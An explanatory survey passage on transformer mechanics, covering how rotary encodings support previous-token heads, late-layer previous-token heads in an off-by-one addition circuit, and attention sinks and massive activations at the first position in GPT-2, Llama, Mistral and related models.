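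Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, studied what Gemma 7B uses the different frequencies for. They also gave a recipe for a previous-token head. Let every query be the same vector $\psi$, whatever the token, and let every key be $\psi$ turned by one extra step. The score at distance $d$ is then

$$s(d) = \sum_{k=1}^{128} \|\psi_k\|^2 \cos\big(g_k(d-1)\big),$$

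where $\|\psi_k\|$ is the length of pair $k$. At $d = 1$ every cosine is 1, so the previous token has the highest possible score.

With $d - r$ in place of $d - 1$, the peak moves to distance $r$. RoPE therefore does not favour nearby tokens by itself, although people often give such a preference as the reason for using it. Barbero and colleagues also show that for random queries and keys the expected score is zero at every distance, so a previous-token head has to learn suitable queries and keys.

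### The mechanism in numbers

Take a head with a single frequency of 1 radian per token, so that its score is $\cos(d-1)$. The current token and the one two steps back score only 0.54, but distance 7 comes close to a perfect match. Adding a second frequency of 0.5 changes this:

| Distance | Frequency 1 | Frequency 0.5 | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
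| 1 (previous token) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.99 | −0.01 |
| 13 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 14 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Distance 7 is six steps past the previous token, so the faster pair has turned six radians, almost a full turn (about 6.28). The slower pair has made only about half a turn and points the opposite way, so the two cancel. The next false match is at distance 14, because both pairs complete a whole number of turns after 12.57 steps, and distance 13 scores almost as high. Adding a third frequency of 0.25 would lower the score at distance 14 to 0.30 and move the next strong false match to distance 26.

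These scores need a scale before they can be turned into attention weights. Suppose the scale is 10 and the current token is at position 7, so that distance 7 is the start of the text. With frequency 1 alone, the previous token gets a weight of 0.59 and position 0 gets 0.40. With the average of both frequencies, the previous token gets 0.90 and position 0 gets almost nothing, while the tokens on either side of the previous token rise from about 0.01 to 0.05 each.

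That last change shows why the fast pairs matter. Slow pairs rule out false matches far away, but they hardly distinguish one position from the next. A pair that turns by 0.1 radians per token gives a difference of only 0.005, as in the helix example, while one that turns by a full radian gives 0.46.

A larger scale also helps. At a scale of 100, frequency 1 alone would put 0.98 of the attention on the previous token in this eight-token text. Barbero and colleagues prove that, for any maximum text length, a head with RoPE can bring its attention to the previous token as close to 1 as desired if its query and key vectors are long enough. The proof uses the fact that rotation at a frequency such as 1 never completes a whole number of turns after a whole number of tokens, so no other distance matches perfectly.

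### What Gemma 7B does

To find out which frequencies the trained model uses, Barbero and colleagues measured the length of each query and key pair, averaged over ten Shakespeare quotations. These lengths limit how much a pair can add to an attention score. The low-frequency pairs were much longer in most of the model, and the high-frequency pairs stood out mainly in the first and last layers.

In layer 0 (layer 1 in the paper's tables), two of the 16 heads relied strongly on the fast pairs. L0H5 attends to the current token and L0H8 to the previous one. Another head that attends to the current token is in the last layer. Heavy use of the fast pairs was a consistent sign of a positional head, so it could be used to search for candidates without first looking at attention patterns.

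For L0H8, the paper lists scores from one short text. The previous token scored between 13.7 and 35.3, and the current token scored between −1.5 and 5.2. The smallest gap between the two at any position was 10.6, which gives the previous token about 40,000 times the weight of the current one.

The heads match the recipe less exactly than these scores might suggest. If queries and turned keys pointed in the same direction, each score would reach the maximum that their lengths allow. L0H5 reached roughly 70–80% of this maximum, but L0H8 reached only 18–45%. Barbero and colleagues expected a larger gap for L0H8, because its keys have to include the right extra turn for every pair. They still regard the result as strikingly similar to their construction. There is good evidence that L0H8 uses fast frequencies to pick out the previous position, but it may not follow the recipe exactly.

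The paper also reports a general preference for slow frequencies in Llama 3.1 8B. But the positional head it shows from that model attends to the current token, so its detailed evidence on previous-token heads comes only from Gemma 7B.

One Gemma 7B head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. In "I'm", for example, the "m" attends to the apostrophe. An apostrophe one step back scores about 7, BOS about 2, and everything else at most around 0, so the apostrophe gets about 150 times the weight of BOS. The fast pairs seem to detect whether the apostrophe is directly before the current token. A slow pair raises the score for BOS and lowers it for other tokens. This pair turns by only about 0.0002 radians per token, or about a quarter turn over 8,000 tokens, so the head can recognise BOS from far away.

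Do models need the fastest frequencies at all? Barbero and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 2B from scratch with different parts of RoPE removed, and measured perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error for which lower is better:

| Position encoding | Wikipedia | FlanV2 (instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| Full RoPE | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Without the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Without the slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
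| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Removing the fastest-turning quarter of the pairs made almost no difference on Wikipedia and slightly hurt performance on FlanV2. The fastest remaining pair would turn by about 0.1 radians per token, which makes a sharp peak at distance 1 hard to build. Perhaps these models used a slope and a penalty, as GPT-2 small does, or had blurrier attention. Finding out would require looking at their attention patterns, because perplexity can't distinguish the two.

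### Without position encodings

Barbero and colleagues also prove that a single head without any position encoding cannot reliably attend to the previous token. The proof uses only the sequence BOS, "had", "had". Both copies of "had" enter the head as the same vector, so they have the same key and the last position must give them equal attention. BOS also gets some attention, so each copy gets less than half.

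The result applies to a head on its own, as in layer 0. In a deeper model, an earlier layer can make the two "had" tokens differ. If a head in layer 0 attends evenly, BOS makes up 1/2 of its average at the first "had" but only 1/3 at the second. The residual streams at the two tokens then differ, and a later head could learn to distinguish them. The paper makes this point and cites an existing proof that a stack of layers can in principle recover positions from the mask alone.

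GPT-2 small is at least a partial example of this in a trained model. When its position vectors were averaged in blocks of ten, neighbouring positions within a block no longer had separate vectors, but L2H2 and L4H11 still found the previous token. The averaging did not remove all position information, since the blurred vectors still held a rough version of it. GPT-2's heads also have trouble with repeated tokens, which fits the proof, since it relies on them.

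The difference in position encoding may explain why the two models find the previous token in different layers. In Gemma, RoPE makes distance available to the first attention layer, while GPT-2 small appears to refine its position information over several layers before L4H11 can use it. Two models are too few to establish that the encoding is responsible, since they also differ in size, training data and much else.

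### Previous-token heads near the end of the model

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found some previous-token heads in the last third of the layers of several models, where these heads copy the results of earlier computation.

In the off-by-one addition task, the model saw examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" and then had to complete "3+3=" with 7. The researchers used path patching to trace the extra 1 back through Gemma 2 9B. They first found six heads in layers 25 to 39 that attend from the last "=" to the answers in earlier examples and write the "+1" into the residual stream. They then found eight previous-token heads in layers 29 to 38 that affect the values of those six heads.

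The example "1+1=3" illustrates the proposed role of the previous-token heads. At "=", the model predicts 2, but the next token is 3. At the position of the 3, the previous-token heads attend to "=" and copy information about the expected answer. That position then contains both the expected and the actual answer, so later heads can detect the difference and apply it to the new sum.

Here, the previous-token heads influence what later heads copy, whereas in the induction circuit a previous-token head supplies the keys and so influences where a later head attends. This role may also explain why the previous-token heads come so late, since the expected answer has to exist before a head can copy it. When the researchers translated the intermediate layers of Gemma 2 9B into predictions, those for ordinary and off-by-one prompts began to diverge clearly only after layer 25.

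Ablation supports the account. With 16 examples, Gemma 2 9B gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. When Ye and colleagues replaced the output of the previous-token heads with the same heads' output from a prompt with ordinary sums, the model almost completely reverted to ordinary addition. In a second test, they added the heads' output from off-by-one prompts to a prompt that only asked the model to repeat a number. This made the next higher number more likely, as expected, but also the next lower one. The researchers attribute that to differences between the tasks and to averaging over several answer positions.

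They found the same types of head in three other models:

| Model | Layers in total | Previous-token heads found | Their layers | Layers of the heads that write "+1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 8 | 29–38 | 25–39 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 7 | 27–30 | 29–31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 5 | 21–24 | 23–26 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 3 | 29 | 30–31 |

This table probably omits parts of the circuit. In Gemma 2 9B, L25H13 helps write the "+1", but all eight previous-token heads come after it, so none can supply its input. In Llama 2 7B, one of the seven heads, L29H1, does not strictly attend to the previous token in this task. At an answer, it attends to the "=" of a neighbouring example.

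We can infer little from these numbers about how common previous-token heads are in late layers. Gemma 2 9B has 672 heads, and Ye and colleagues selected the eight for their effect on this task, then described their attention at the positions that mattered for it. Many heads in the circuit attend to BOS at other positions, so on ordinary text some of the eight might put much less than half their attention on the previous token. A head that always attends to the previous token would also be missing from the list if it had no effect on the sums.

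Surveys of all heads avoid this selection, but they need a measure that distinguishes previous-token heads from others. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) calculates how much each kind of token usually attends to each other kind, and ranks heads by how far their output departs from what these averages predict. A previous-token head's output should often depart from the prediction, since the head attends from "roof" to "the" when the two are adjacent and hardly at all when they are not. The ranking does bring out positional heads, but it also brings out heads that respond to the content of the context, so a high rank alone cannot identify a previous-token head. Counting previous-token heads by layer still requires measuring each head's attention to the previous position.

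## GPT-2 small, Llama 2 and Llama 3.2: how the first position is marked, and from which layer

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, averaged the attention scores of Llama 2 7B over 256 sentences of 16 tokens each. In layers 0 and 1, recent tokens received the most attention. From layer 2 upwards, heads throughout the model attended heavily to the first token. The change comes at layer 2 because the MLP in layer 1 writes two very large values into the residual stream at position 0, which later heads can use to identify that position.

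### What happens without the first tokens

Xiao and colleagues came across this pattern while trying to run models on endless text. To save memory, a program can keep the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. When it kept only the last 1,024 tokens, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book, so its predictions were useless. When it kept the first four tokens and the last 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised perplexity only to 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

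The collapse happens because softmax weights must sum to 1. If position 0 has a weight of 0.9 and then disappears, each remaining weight becomes ten times larger. According to MIT Han Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, the term "attention sink" comes from graph theory, where a sink is a node with no outgoing connections.

Keeping only the first token was not quite enough for Llama 2 7B, whose perplexity was 11.88 with one initial token, 9.59 with four and 9.54 with eight. Xiao and colleagues suspect this comes from training. Llama 2's developers added BOS before cutting the text into chunks, so position 0 of a training chunk usually held an ordinary token.

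### From an unmixed vector to a fixed key

The causal mask makes position 0 unusual from the first layer. A head at position 0 can attend only to that position, so its output comes from a single value vector. At later positions, the output is usually an average of several value vectors, which partly cancel if they point in different directions.

Peng and colleagues estimate the effect with a simple model. All value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine $\alpha$ with a common direction, and are otherwise random. If a head gives them the weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of its output $c$ is

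$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2.$$

At position 0 the sum is 1, so the output has length 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and attention spread evenly over four positions, the length drops to about 0.66. Without BOS, the attention output in layer 0 of Llama 3.1 8B had an average length of 0.87 at position 0, 0.73 at position 4 and 0.59 at position 64.

This difference is modest, but the MLPs can amplify it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors at position 0 already form a separate cluster before the layer 1 MLP once the output of L0H29 is subtracted. After that MLP, they are much longer and point in nearly the same direction for every text.

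The result is a massive activation, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* as a value above 100 that is also at least about 1,000 times the median in the same layer. In Llama 2 13B, only two of the 5,120 coordinates at position 0 meet this definition, with magnitudes of 1,264 and 781, while the median is 0.4.

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single input coordinate controls whether an MLP produces such values. The coordinate is the same for every text in a given model. Each hidden unit in a Llama-style MLP multiplies two functions of the input. If one coordinate $z$ dominates the input, an active unit produces roughly $abz^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are its weights for that coordinate, so doubling $z$ quadruples the unit's output. According to Mao and colleagues,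 the MLP's output then reduces to a mixture of a few columns of its last matrix, and these columns already have the shape of a massive activation.

The next attention block normalises its input before computing keys. Llama models divide each coordinate by the root mean square of all coordinates,

$$\bar x_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} x_j^2}},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $g_i$ a learned factor. For position 0 in Llama 2 13B, the two massive activations alone make the denominator about 21. Before the learned factor, they become about 61 and 38, while an ordinary value of 0.4 shrinks to 0.02. The key is then almost entirely a fixed combination of two columns of the key matrix, and the token at position 0 has very little influence on it.

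Later blocks barely change the normalised vector, because they add small vectors to a very long one. If a block adds $\delta$, the normalised vector changes by roughly the part of $\delta$ perpendicular to $x$, divided by the same large denominator. Peng and colleagues use this calculation to argue that the direction also stays stable during training, which gives the heads a steady target to learn.

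The queries also have to match the key. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that scores between ordinary tokens were mostly negative, while tokens with massive activations received slightly positive scores, which is enough to attract most of the attention. For example, if position 0 hypothetically scored 1 and a hundred other positions each scored −5, position 0 would get about 80% of the weight.

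### Dimension 447 in GPT-2 small

In one analysis of GPT-2 small with a BOS token at position 0, the MLP in layer 2 raises coordinate 447 at that position to about 3,000. The same weights also raise this coordinate at later positions, but the values there are typically a hundred times smaller.

Increasing this value slightly just after normalisation raised attention to position 0 in 99.9% of combinations of head and position in layers 4 to 11. Lowering the value had the opposite effect.

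Each head's key matrix maps coordinate 447 to a fixed direction, and from layer 4 upwards, nearly all queries point at least partly along it. The residual streams at different positions are similar, often with a cosine similarity above 0.5, so a head can learn a query component that nearly every position shares.

In L7H0, most queries have a negative score for position 0 once the learned bias that GPT-2 adds to every key is included. The bias has a large effect at position 0 because the key there is short. The keys at later positions are longer and mostly point further away from the queries, so their scores are even lower. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a head can attend to position 0 even when its queries match that key poorly.

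The same analysis found massive activations at position 0 in two newer models. In Llama 3.2 3B, they appear abruptly in layer 1's MLP and stay smaller than in GPT-2. In Gemma 2 2B, coordinate 334 grows gradually across the layers. Gemma 2 normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which may prevent a sudden jump. A learned factor of about 6 then enlarges coordinate 334 in nearly every layer. In both models, increasing the massive activation again increased attention to position 0.

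Heads can attend strongly to the first position without very large values there, though. The same analysis included a version of GPT-2 trained with a separate learned vector that replaced the residual stream at BOS after each layer. These vectors stayed between −3 and 3, but heads still gave BOS substantial attention. The ordinary GPT-2 runs trained for comparison became unstable after about 8 billion tokens, so they provide little evidence about which design is better. Peng and colleagues got a similar result by reserving 16 coordinates for position 0 and the rest for all other positions. Their 1-billion-parameter model had much smaller values at position 0 than an ordinary one, but a higher sink rate (about 71%, against 54%). Heads evidently need the first position to have a distinctive direction after normalisation, and a massive activation is one way to provide it.

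Giving attention heads another target can prevent massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model in which every head had one additional learned key and value that did not depend on the text. Most attention went to the additional key, and no massive activations formed. Massive activations still formed when the additional key and value were fixed at zero.

### The layers in Llama 2 and other models

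Sun and colleagues located the massive activations in many models, mostly on inputs without a BOS token. The activations usually appear within a single layer near the start, stay almost constant through the middle of the model and shrink in the last few layers. In Llama 2 70B, the activations exceed 15,000.

In GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B, massive activations occur only at position 0. Llama 2 7B also has them at the first full stop or line break, and Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B have them at further punctuation marks and at some words with little content, such as "of". These tokens attract attention too, so a sink head may divide its attention between position 0 and a full stop.

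The models depend heavily on these few values. When Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero in the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero had no effect. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 other texts left accuracy at 68.94%, so they carry almost no information about the text.

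Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, used a different method to identify the MLPs responsible in Llama 2. He sorted the directions of the residual stream by how strongly they affect the scores of the words in the vocabulary, then filtered out some of them. In Llama 2 13B, the MLP in layer 3 writes a long vector at position 0, almost entirely in the 5% of directions that affect those scores least. Filtering out these directions badly damaged the model, even when the filter applied only to position 0. Swapping their content between texts at all other positions did much less damage.

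Using such weak directions makes sense because a large value there barely interferes with predicting the next word. The model still has to predict a word from position 0, so in the last few layers its heads and MLPs replace the long vector with a prediction of how texts begin.

The table below compares the results for different models. Sun and colleagues count layers from 1, so their layer numbers are one lower here than in their paper.

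| Model | Layer that first produces massive activations | First layer with a clear sink at position 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2 | 4 at the latest |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3 | 4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2, with a further step in 8 | 9 at the latest |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 with BOS, 2 without |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0 with BOS, 2 without |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 with BOS, hardly any without |
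| Gemma 2 2B | gradual | not reported |
| Qwen3 4B | about 7 | just after 7 |

For Llama 2, the table combines results from Xiao and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Cancedda. Sun and colleagues mention only the later step in the 70B model. The sink layers for Llama 3 and Mistral, and both entries for Qwen3, come from Peng and colleagues.

In most of these models, the sink begins one layer after the massive activation. This fits the mechanism, because the MLP comes after the attention block within a layer. The exceptions are Llama 3 and Mistral with BOS, where many heads attend to position 0 before any MLP has run.

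### Removing and repeating BOS

The removal test described earlier lowered the sink rate of Llama 3.1 8B by only about four points, but nearly eliminated the sink in Mistral 7B. Peng and colleagues give averages over all layers, over layers 1 and up, over layers 2 and up, and so on. The differences between these averages reveal the approximate sink rate of each early layer:

| Model | BOS | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
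|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | with | 37% | 99% | 100% |
| | without | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | with | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| | without | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | with | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| | without | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | with | 62% | 99% | 100% |
| | without | 0% | 2% | 2–3% |

Without BOS, no heads in layer 1 of the Llama models use the first position as a sink, but practically all heads in layer 2 do. An ordinary word at position 0 evidently has to pass through the MLP in layer 1 before heads can use it as a sink. BOS doesn't need this step, because heads in layer 0 can recognise it by its input vector, which is the same in every text.

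Peng and colleagues attribute the contrast with Mistral to Mistral's sliding window. Their explanation also assumes that Llama's training text always had BOS in the first position, but Xiao and colleagues report that for Llama 2 this position usually held an ordinary token. Peng and colleagues tested only later Llama models, which may have been trained differently. If Xiao and colleagues are right, Llama 2's training would have favored a marker that works for any token.

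In a second test, Peng and colleagues repeated the first token up to eight times and measured the loss on the rest of the text. They repeated BOS if the input began with it, and the first ordinary token otherwise.

| Model | BOS once | BOS eight times | First word once | First word eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.66 | 2.93 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.22 | 3.92 | 3.32 | 3.66 |
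| Mistral 7B | 2.44 | 2.91 | 2.39 | 2.44 |

Repeating BOS did more harm in every model. Peng and colleagues conclude that Llama's marker for position 0 makes a more stable sink than the BOS vector does. These losses seem too weak to support that conclusion, because a run of eight BOS tokens probably never occurred in training, while repeated words do occur in real text. Both Llama models predicted better with a single BOS than without it. Mistral did slightly better without BOS, although the model then had almost no sink at position 0.

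### Moving BOS and forcing a token to attend to itself

*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* separates BOS from position 0 by swapping it with the token at position 15. The tests used 100 texts of 64 tokens from Wikipedia, with these sink rates:

| Model | Position 0, BOS in place | Position 0, BOS moved | Position 15, BOS moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93% | 92% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99% | 89% | 43% |
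| Mistral 7B | 98% | 17% | 64% |

In Llama 2 7B, 92% of the heads passed the threshold at one position and 76% at the other, so at least 68% must have passed it at both, dividing their attention between two sinks. In Mistral, the sink mostly moved with BOS.

The moved BOS became a sink in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, no earlier than an ordinary first token would, and in layer 0 of Llama 3.2 3B. The study also reports massive activations at the moved BOS from layer 0 of Llama 3.2 3B, one layer earlier than in the table above. The two analyses may differ in how they label layers or in how large an activation must be to count as massive.

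The remaining experiments leave out BOS and test what makes position 0 special. One candidate is rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates every key except the one at position 0. The researchers gave this key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. The sink rate changed by at most 2.4 percentage points in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2 7B and Pythia 1B, but rose from 3% to 15% in Mistral. The unrotated key is therefore not the main cause, but the test left the queries unchanged, so it cannot rule out every effect of RoPE.

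The other candidate is the causal mask. To test it, the researchers made the token at position 15 attend only to itself, as position 0 has to. They did this in all layers, in the first three, or in layer 0 alone, and measured the sink rate at position 15:

| Model | Unchanged | All layers | Layers 0–2 | Layer 0 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 84% | 77% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 74% | 67% | 13% |
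| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 51% | 47% | 0% |
| Pythia 1B | 0% | 47% | 43% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | 4% | 15% | 14% | 14% |

The same intervention in the middle or late layers did almost nothing. In the early layers, making an ordinary token in the middle of a text attend to itself was enough to turn it into a sink, and massive activations also appeared at that token. This is strong evidence for the first step of the mechanism. The layers needed differ between models. Layer 0 is enough in Pythia, but in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 the token must stay unmixed for longer.

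### Repeated words with one exception

Forcing a token to attend to itself also cuts it off from the preceding text, which could have other effects. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* therefore includes a test that uses 64 copies of one token, such as "home home home", without changing the attention weights. A head that averages identical value vectors outputs that same vector, so every position is as unmixed as position 0.

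Massive activations then appeared at all positions in Llama 3.2 3B, and attention spread across those positions. The sink rate at position 0 was 0% in all five models, as Gu and colleagues had found for Llama and Mistral.

One different token is enough to change this. In "home cat home home", every position from "cat" onwards mixes two kinds of value vector, and only position 0 stays unmixed. The sink rate at position 0 depended on where the different token stood:

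| Model | No different token | At position 0 | At position 1 | At position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 77% | 80% | 69% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 55% | 54% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 15% | 16% | 7% |
| Pythia 1B | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The lower rates in the last column also fit. If "cat" is at position 2, positions 0 and 1 are both unmixed and have to share the attention. Two positions cannot both exceed a threshold of 0.5, and at that threshold the rate for Llama 2 7B drops from 65% when "cat" is at position 1 to 8% when it is at position 2.

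Pythia 1B is a problem for this explanation because it shows almost no sink in the repeated-word test, even though it has a sink rate of 73% on ordinary text without BOS and forced self-attention works well in it. Perhaps its early layers need more contrast between the value vectors than two repeated words provide. The researchers leave open whether the similarity of the two words' value vectors matters.

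The experiment also cannot show which feature of the unmixed vector the MLP detects. Peng and colleagues emphasise its greater length, but averaging identical vectors preserves both length and direction. They cite an experiment by Li and others in which increasing the variance of a token's attention output turned the token into a sink, while lengthening its whole residual vector did not. This makes sense because the normalisation before the MLP removes the overall length. A larger attention output can still have an effect because it changes the direction of the residual vector.

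### What BOS itself contributes

Both 2026 studies find that Llama models do not need BOS to form a sink at position 0, and that the lack of mixing at that position is an important cause of the sink. They also find that Mistral depends mainly on BOS.

In Llama, removing BOS affects only layers 0 and 1, but moving it creates a second sink in 43% to 76% of heads. These results are compatible because BOS and the first position can each cause a sink. When BOS is in its usual place, both causes act on the same position, so removing BOS makes little difference from layer 2 upwards.

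The papers disagree more about Mistral. Peng and colleagues consider BOS the sole cause of its sink, but in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, forced self-attention raised the sink rate at position 15 from 4% to 15%. Without BOS, position 0 was a sink for only 3% of Mistral's heads at the usual threshold of 0.3, but for 23% at 0.2. Mistral seems to have a weak version of the mechanism, whose effect mostly falls below the usual threshold. Sun and colleagues also found massive activations at the first token of Mistral 7B without BOS, though in an earlier release.

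Peng and colleagues also trained two 1-billion-parameter models, one on text with BOS and one on text without it. After 20 billion tokens, the sink rate was 36% with BOS and 10% without. After 100 billion tokens, it was 77% with BOS and 80% without, so BOS made the sink form faster but did not make it more common in the end.

They explain the difference by what the model has to predict at position 0. After BOS, the best prediction is always the same distribution of how often each token begins a text. After an ordinary first token, the best prediction depends on that token, so training keeps pulling the vector at position 0 in different directions. This is plausible, but the comparison rests on a single run of each kind.

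A calculation like the one for Llama showed no sinks in layers 0 or 1 of either of these two models after 100 billion tokens. Training with BOS for that many tokens is therefore not enough to produce the very early sinks of Llama 3 and Mistral.

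## Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters: why so many heads attend to the first token

In Llama 3.1 405B, 78% of the heads give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average. One explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute has to put its attention somewhere it does no harm. Another is that attention to the first token stops a deep model from blending the tokens of a long text into one another. Experiments support the first explanation more directly. The two are largely compatible, since a head that adds almost nothing also does very little blending.

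### Three sizes of one model

In their 2025 paper, Barbero and colleagues compared three Llama 3.1 models on the first 64 tokens of 170 texts, including medical articles, emails and chat logs. They used the strict threshold of 0.8. The last column below follows from the others:

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Share above 0.8 | Heads per layer not above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
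| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 5,120 | 73.49% | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 16,128 | 78.29% | 28 |

The share of heads above the threshold grows with model size, but the larger models are also deeper and wider and have more heads in each layer, so the comparison cannot show which of these matters. The last column suggests that the number of heads per layer is a factor. The 70B model has twice as many heads per layer as the 8B model, but the same number per layer at or below the threshold. Perhaps each layer can use only a limited number of heads, and most of the additional ones are idle. The 405B model fits this explanation less well, because it has 28 heads per layer at or below the threshold.

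The choice of threshold also matters, because at 0.3 more than 90% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B already count as sinks, which leaves larger models little room for a higher share. In this family, increasing size seems to strengthen first-token heads more than it adds new ones. Gu and colleagues used the 0.3 threshold to compare model sizes within the GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, and found that the share of sink heads, or sink rate, tended to grow with size only in Pythia. In Llama 2, the sink rate was 92.47% at 7B and 91.69% at 13B.

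### The over-mixing theory

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Each time a head averages over many positions, their vectors become a little more alike. In a simplified transformer without a residual stream or MLPs, the differences shrink exponentially with depth, which is called rank collapse. A related problem, representational collapse, arises as texts get longer. If a text ends in the same token twice, the vectors at the last two positions become almost identical as the text before them grows.

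Barbero and colleagues argue that first-token heads protect against both. They measure mixing by how much a small change in the input vector at position $i$ can alter the vector at position $j$ after $L$ layers, and prove the bound

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar a^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar a^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\, \bar a^{(1)}_{k_1,i}.$$

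A path is a sequence of positions $k$, one after each layer, through which the change can travel. Each factor $\bar a$ is the sum of all heads' attention weights for one step of the path, plus a term for the residual stream if the step stays at the same position. The constant $C$ bounds how much any layer can enlarge a change.

Take four tokens and two layers with one head each, and suppose that the token at position 1 changes. How much of this can reach position 3? In one version, every head attends evenly. In the other, every head puts 0.9 on position 0 and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the other positions it can reach:

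| Path | Even attention | 0.9 on position 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1, then moves to 3 | 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 | 1.1 × 0.033 = 0.037 |
| Moves to 2, then to 3 | 0.333 × 0.25 = 0.083 | 0.05 × 0.033 = 0.002 |
| Moves to 3, then stays there | 0.25 × 1.25 = 0.313 | 0.033 × 1.033 = 0.034 |
| Total | 0.771 | 0.073 |

Attention to position 0 cuts the total to about a tenth. More layers, heads and tokens add paths, so Barbero and colleagues expect stronger sinks in larger models and those trained on longer texts.

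The bound is only an upper limit on the effect, and it treats the attention weights as fixed even though changing a token would also change them. It also doesn't explain why heads attend to position 0 in particular, since a head that always attended to its own position wouldn't mix information between positions either. The small value vector at position 0 could be the reason. Attending there adds little to the residual stream, while a head that attends to its own position still adds that position's value.

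### One changed word in Gemma 7B

To test the theory, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B an encyclopedia paragraph about Shakespeare and changed "the greatest writer in the English language" to "the best writer", which kept the number of tokens the same. They compared the vectors from the two versions at each position and layer. When they removed the BOS token, the change spread much further and the attention patterns became smoother, so the heads averaged over more tokens.

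A second test used prompts asking for the sum of longer and longer lists of numbers. In the last layer, the vectors of different tokens stayed further from their mean when the prompt began with BOS than when it did not, and this difference grew with the length of the list.

Both results match the theory's predictions, but if a model was always trained with BOS, its heads may behave abnormally without it, and greater mixing could be one of several symptoms. The word test also used only one pair of words in one paragraph. A better comparison would use two models that both work well, one with first-token heads and one trained without them.

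Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no attention sinks. The sink rate rose with text length until it levelled off, while the validation losses remained similar.

This supports the theory, but an idle head would also need a stronger sink in longer texts. Suppose position 0 scores 1 and every other token scores −5. Position 0 then gets 76% of the attention in a text of 128 tokens but only 16% in one of 2,048, because the other tokens' small weights add up. To keep 76% in the longer text, its score would have to exceed the others by about 8.8 instead of 6. Both explanations therefore predict that sinks become stronger with longer training texts.

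### A head with nothing to do

The idea that a head attends to a default token when it has nothing to contribute goes back to Clark and colleagues' "no-op" interpretation of attention in BERT. The first token works well as this default because every later position can attend to it, the model can reliably distinguish it from other tokens, and its value vector is small, so attending to it adds little to the head's output.

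For example, the apostrophe head in layer 0 of Gemma 7B attends to BOS unless the previous token is an apostrophe. Barbero and colleagues measured the value vectors in one text and found that BOS had the shortest and the apostrophe the longest. The head's output is therefore large when the previous token is an apostrophe and very small otherwise.

A toy task captures the same behaviour. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call it Bigram-Backcopy. Every sequence starts with a special token and then follows one of two rules:

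- After an ordinary token, the next one is drawn at random with probabilities that depend only on the current token. The probabilities come from pairs of neighbouring characters in Shakespeare's text.
- After one of three trigger tokens, the next token is a copy of the one before the trigger. If "e" is a trigger, "h e" continues with "h".

The three most frequent of the 64 tokens are triggers. The first rule applies at non-trigger tokens and uses only the current token, so the model doesn't need information from other positions. The second rule applies at triggers and requires the model to fetch the previous token. One head can handle both rules by attending to the previous token at triggers and to the first token everywhere else.

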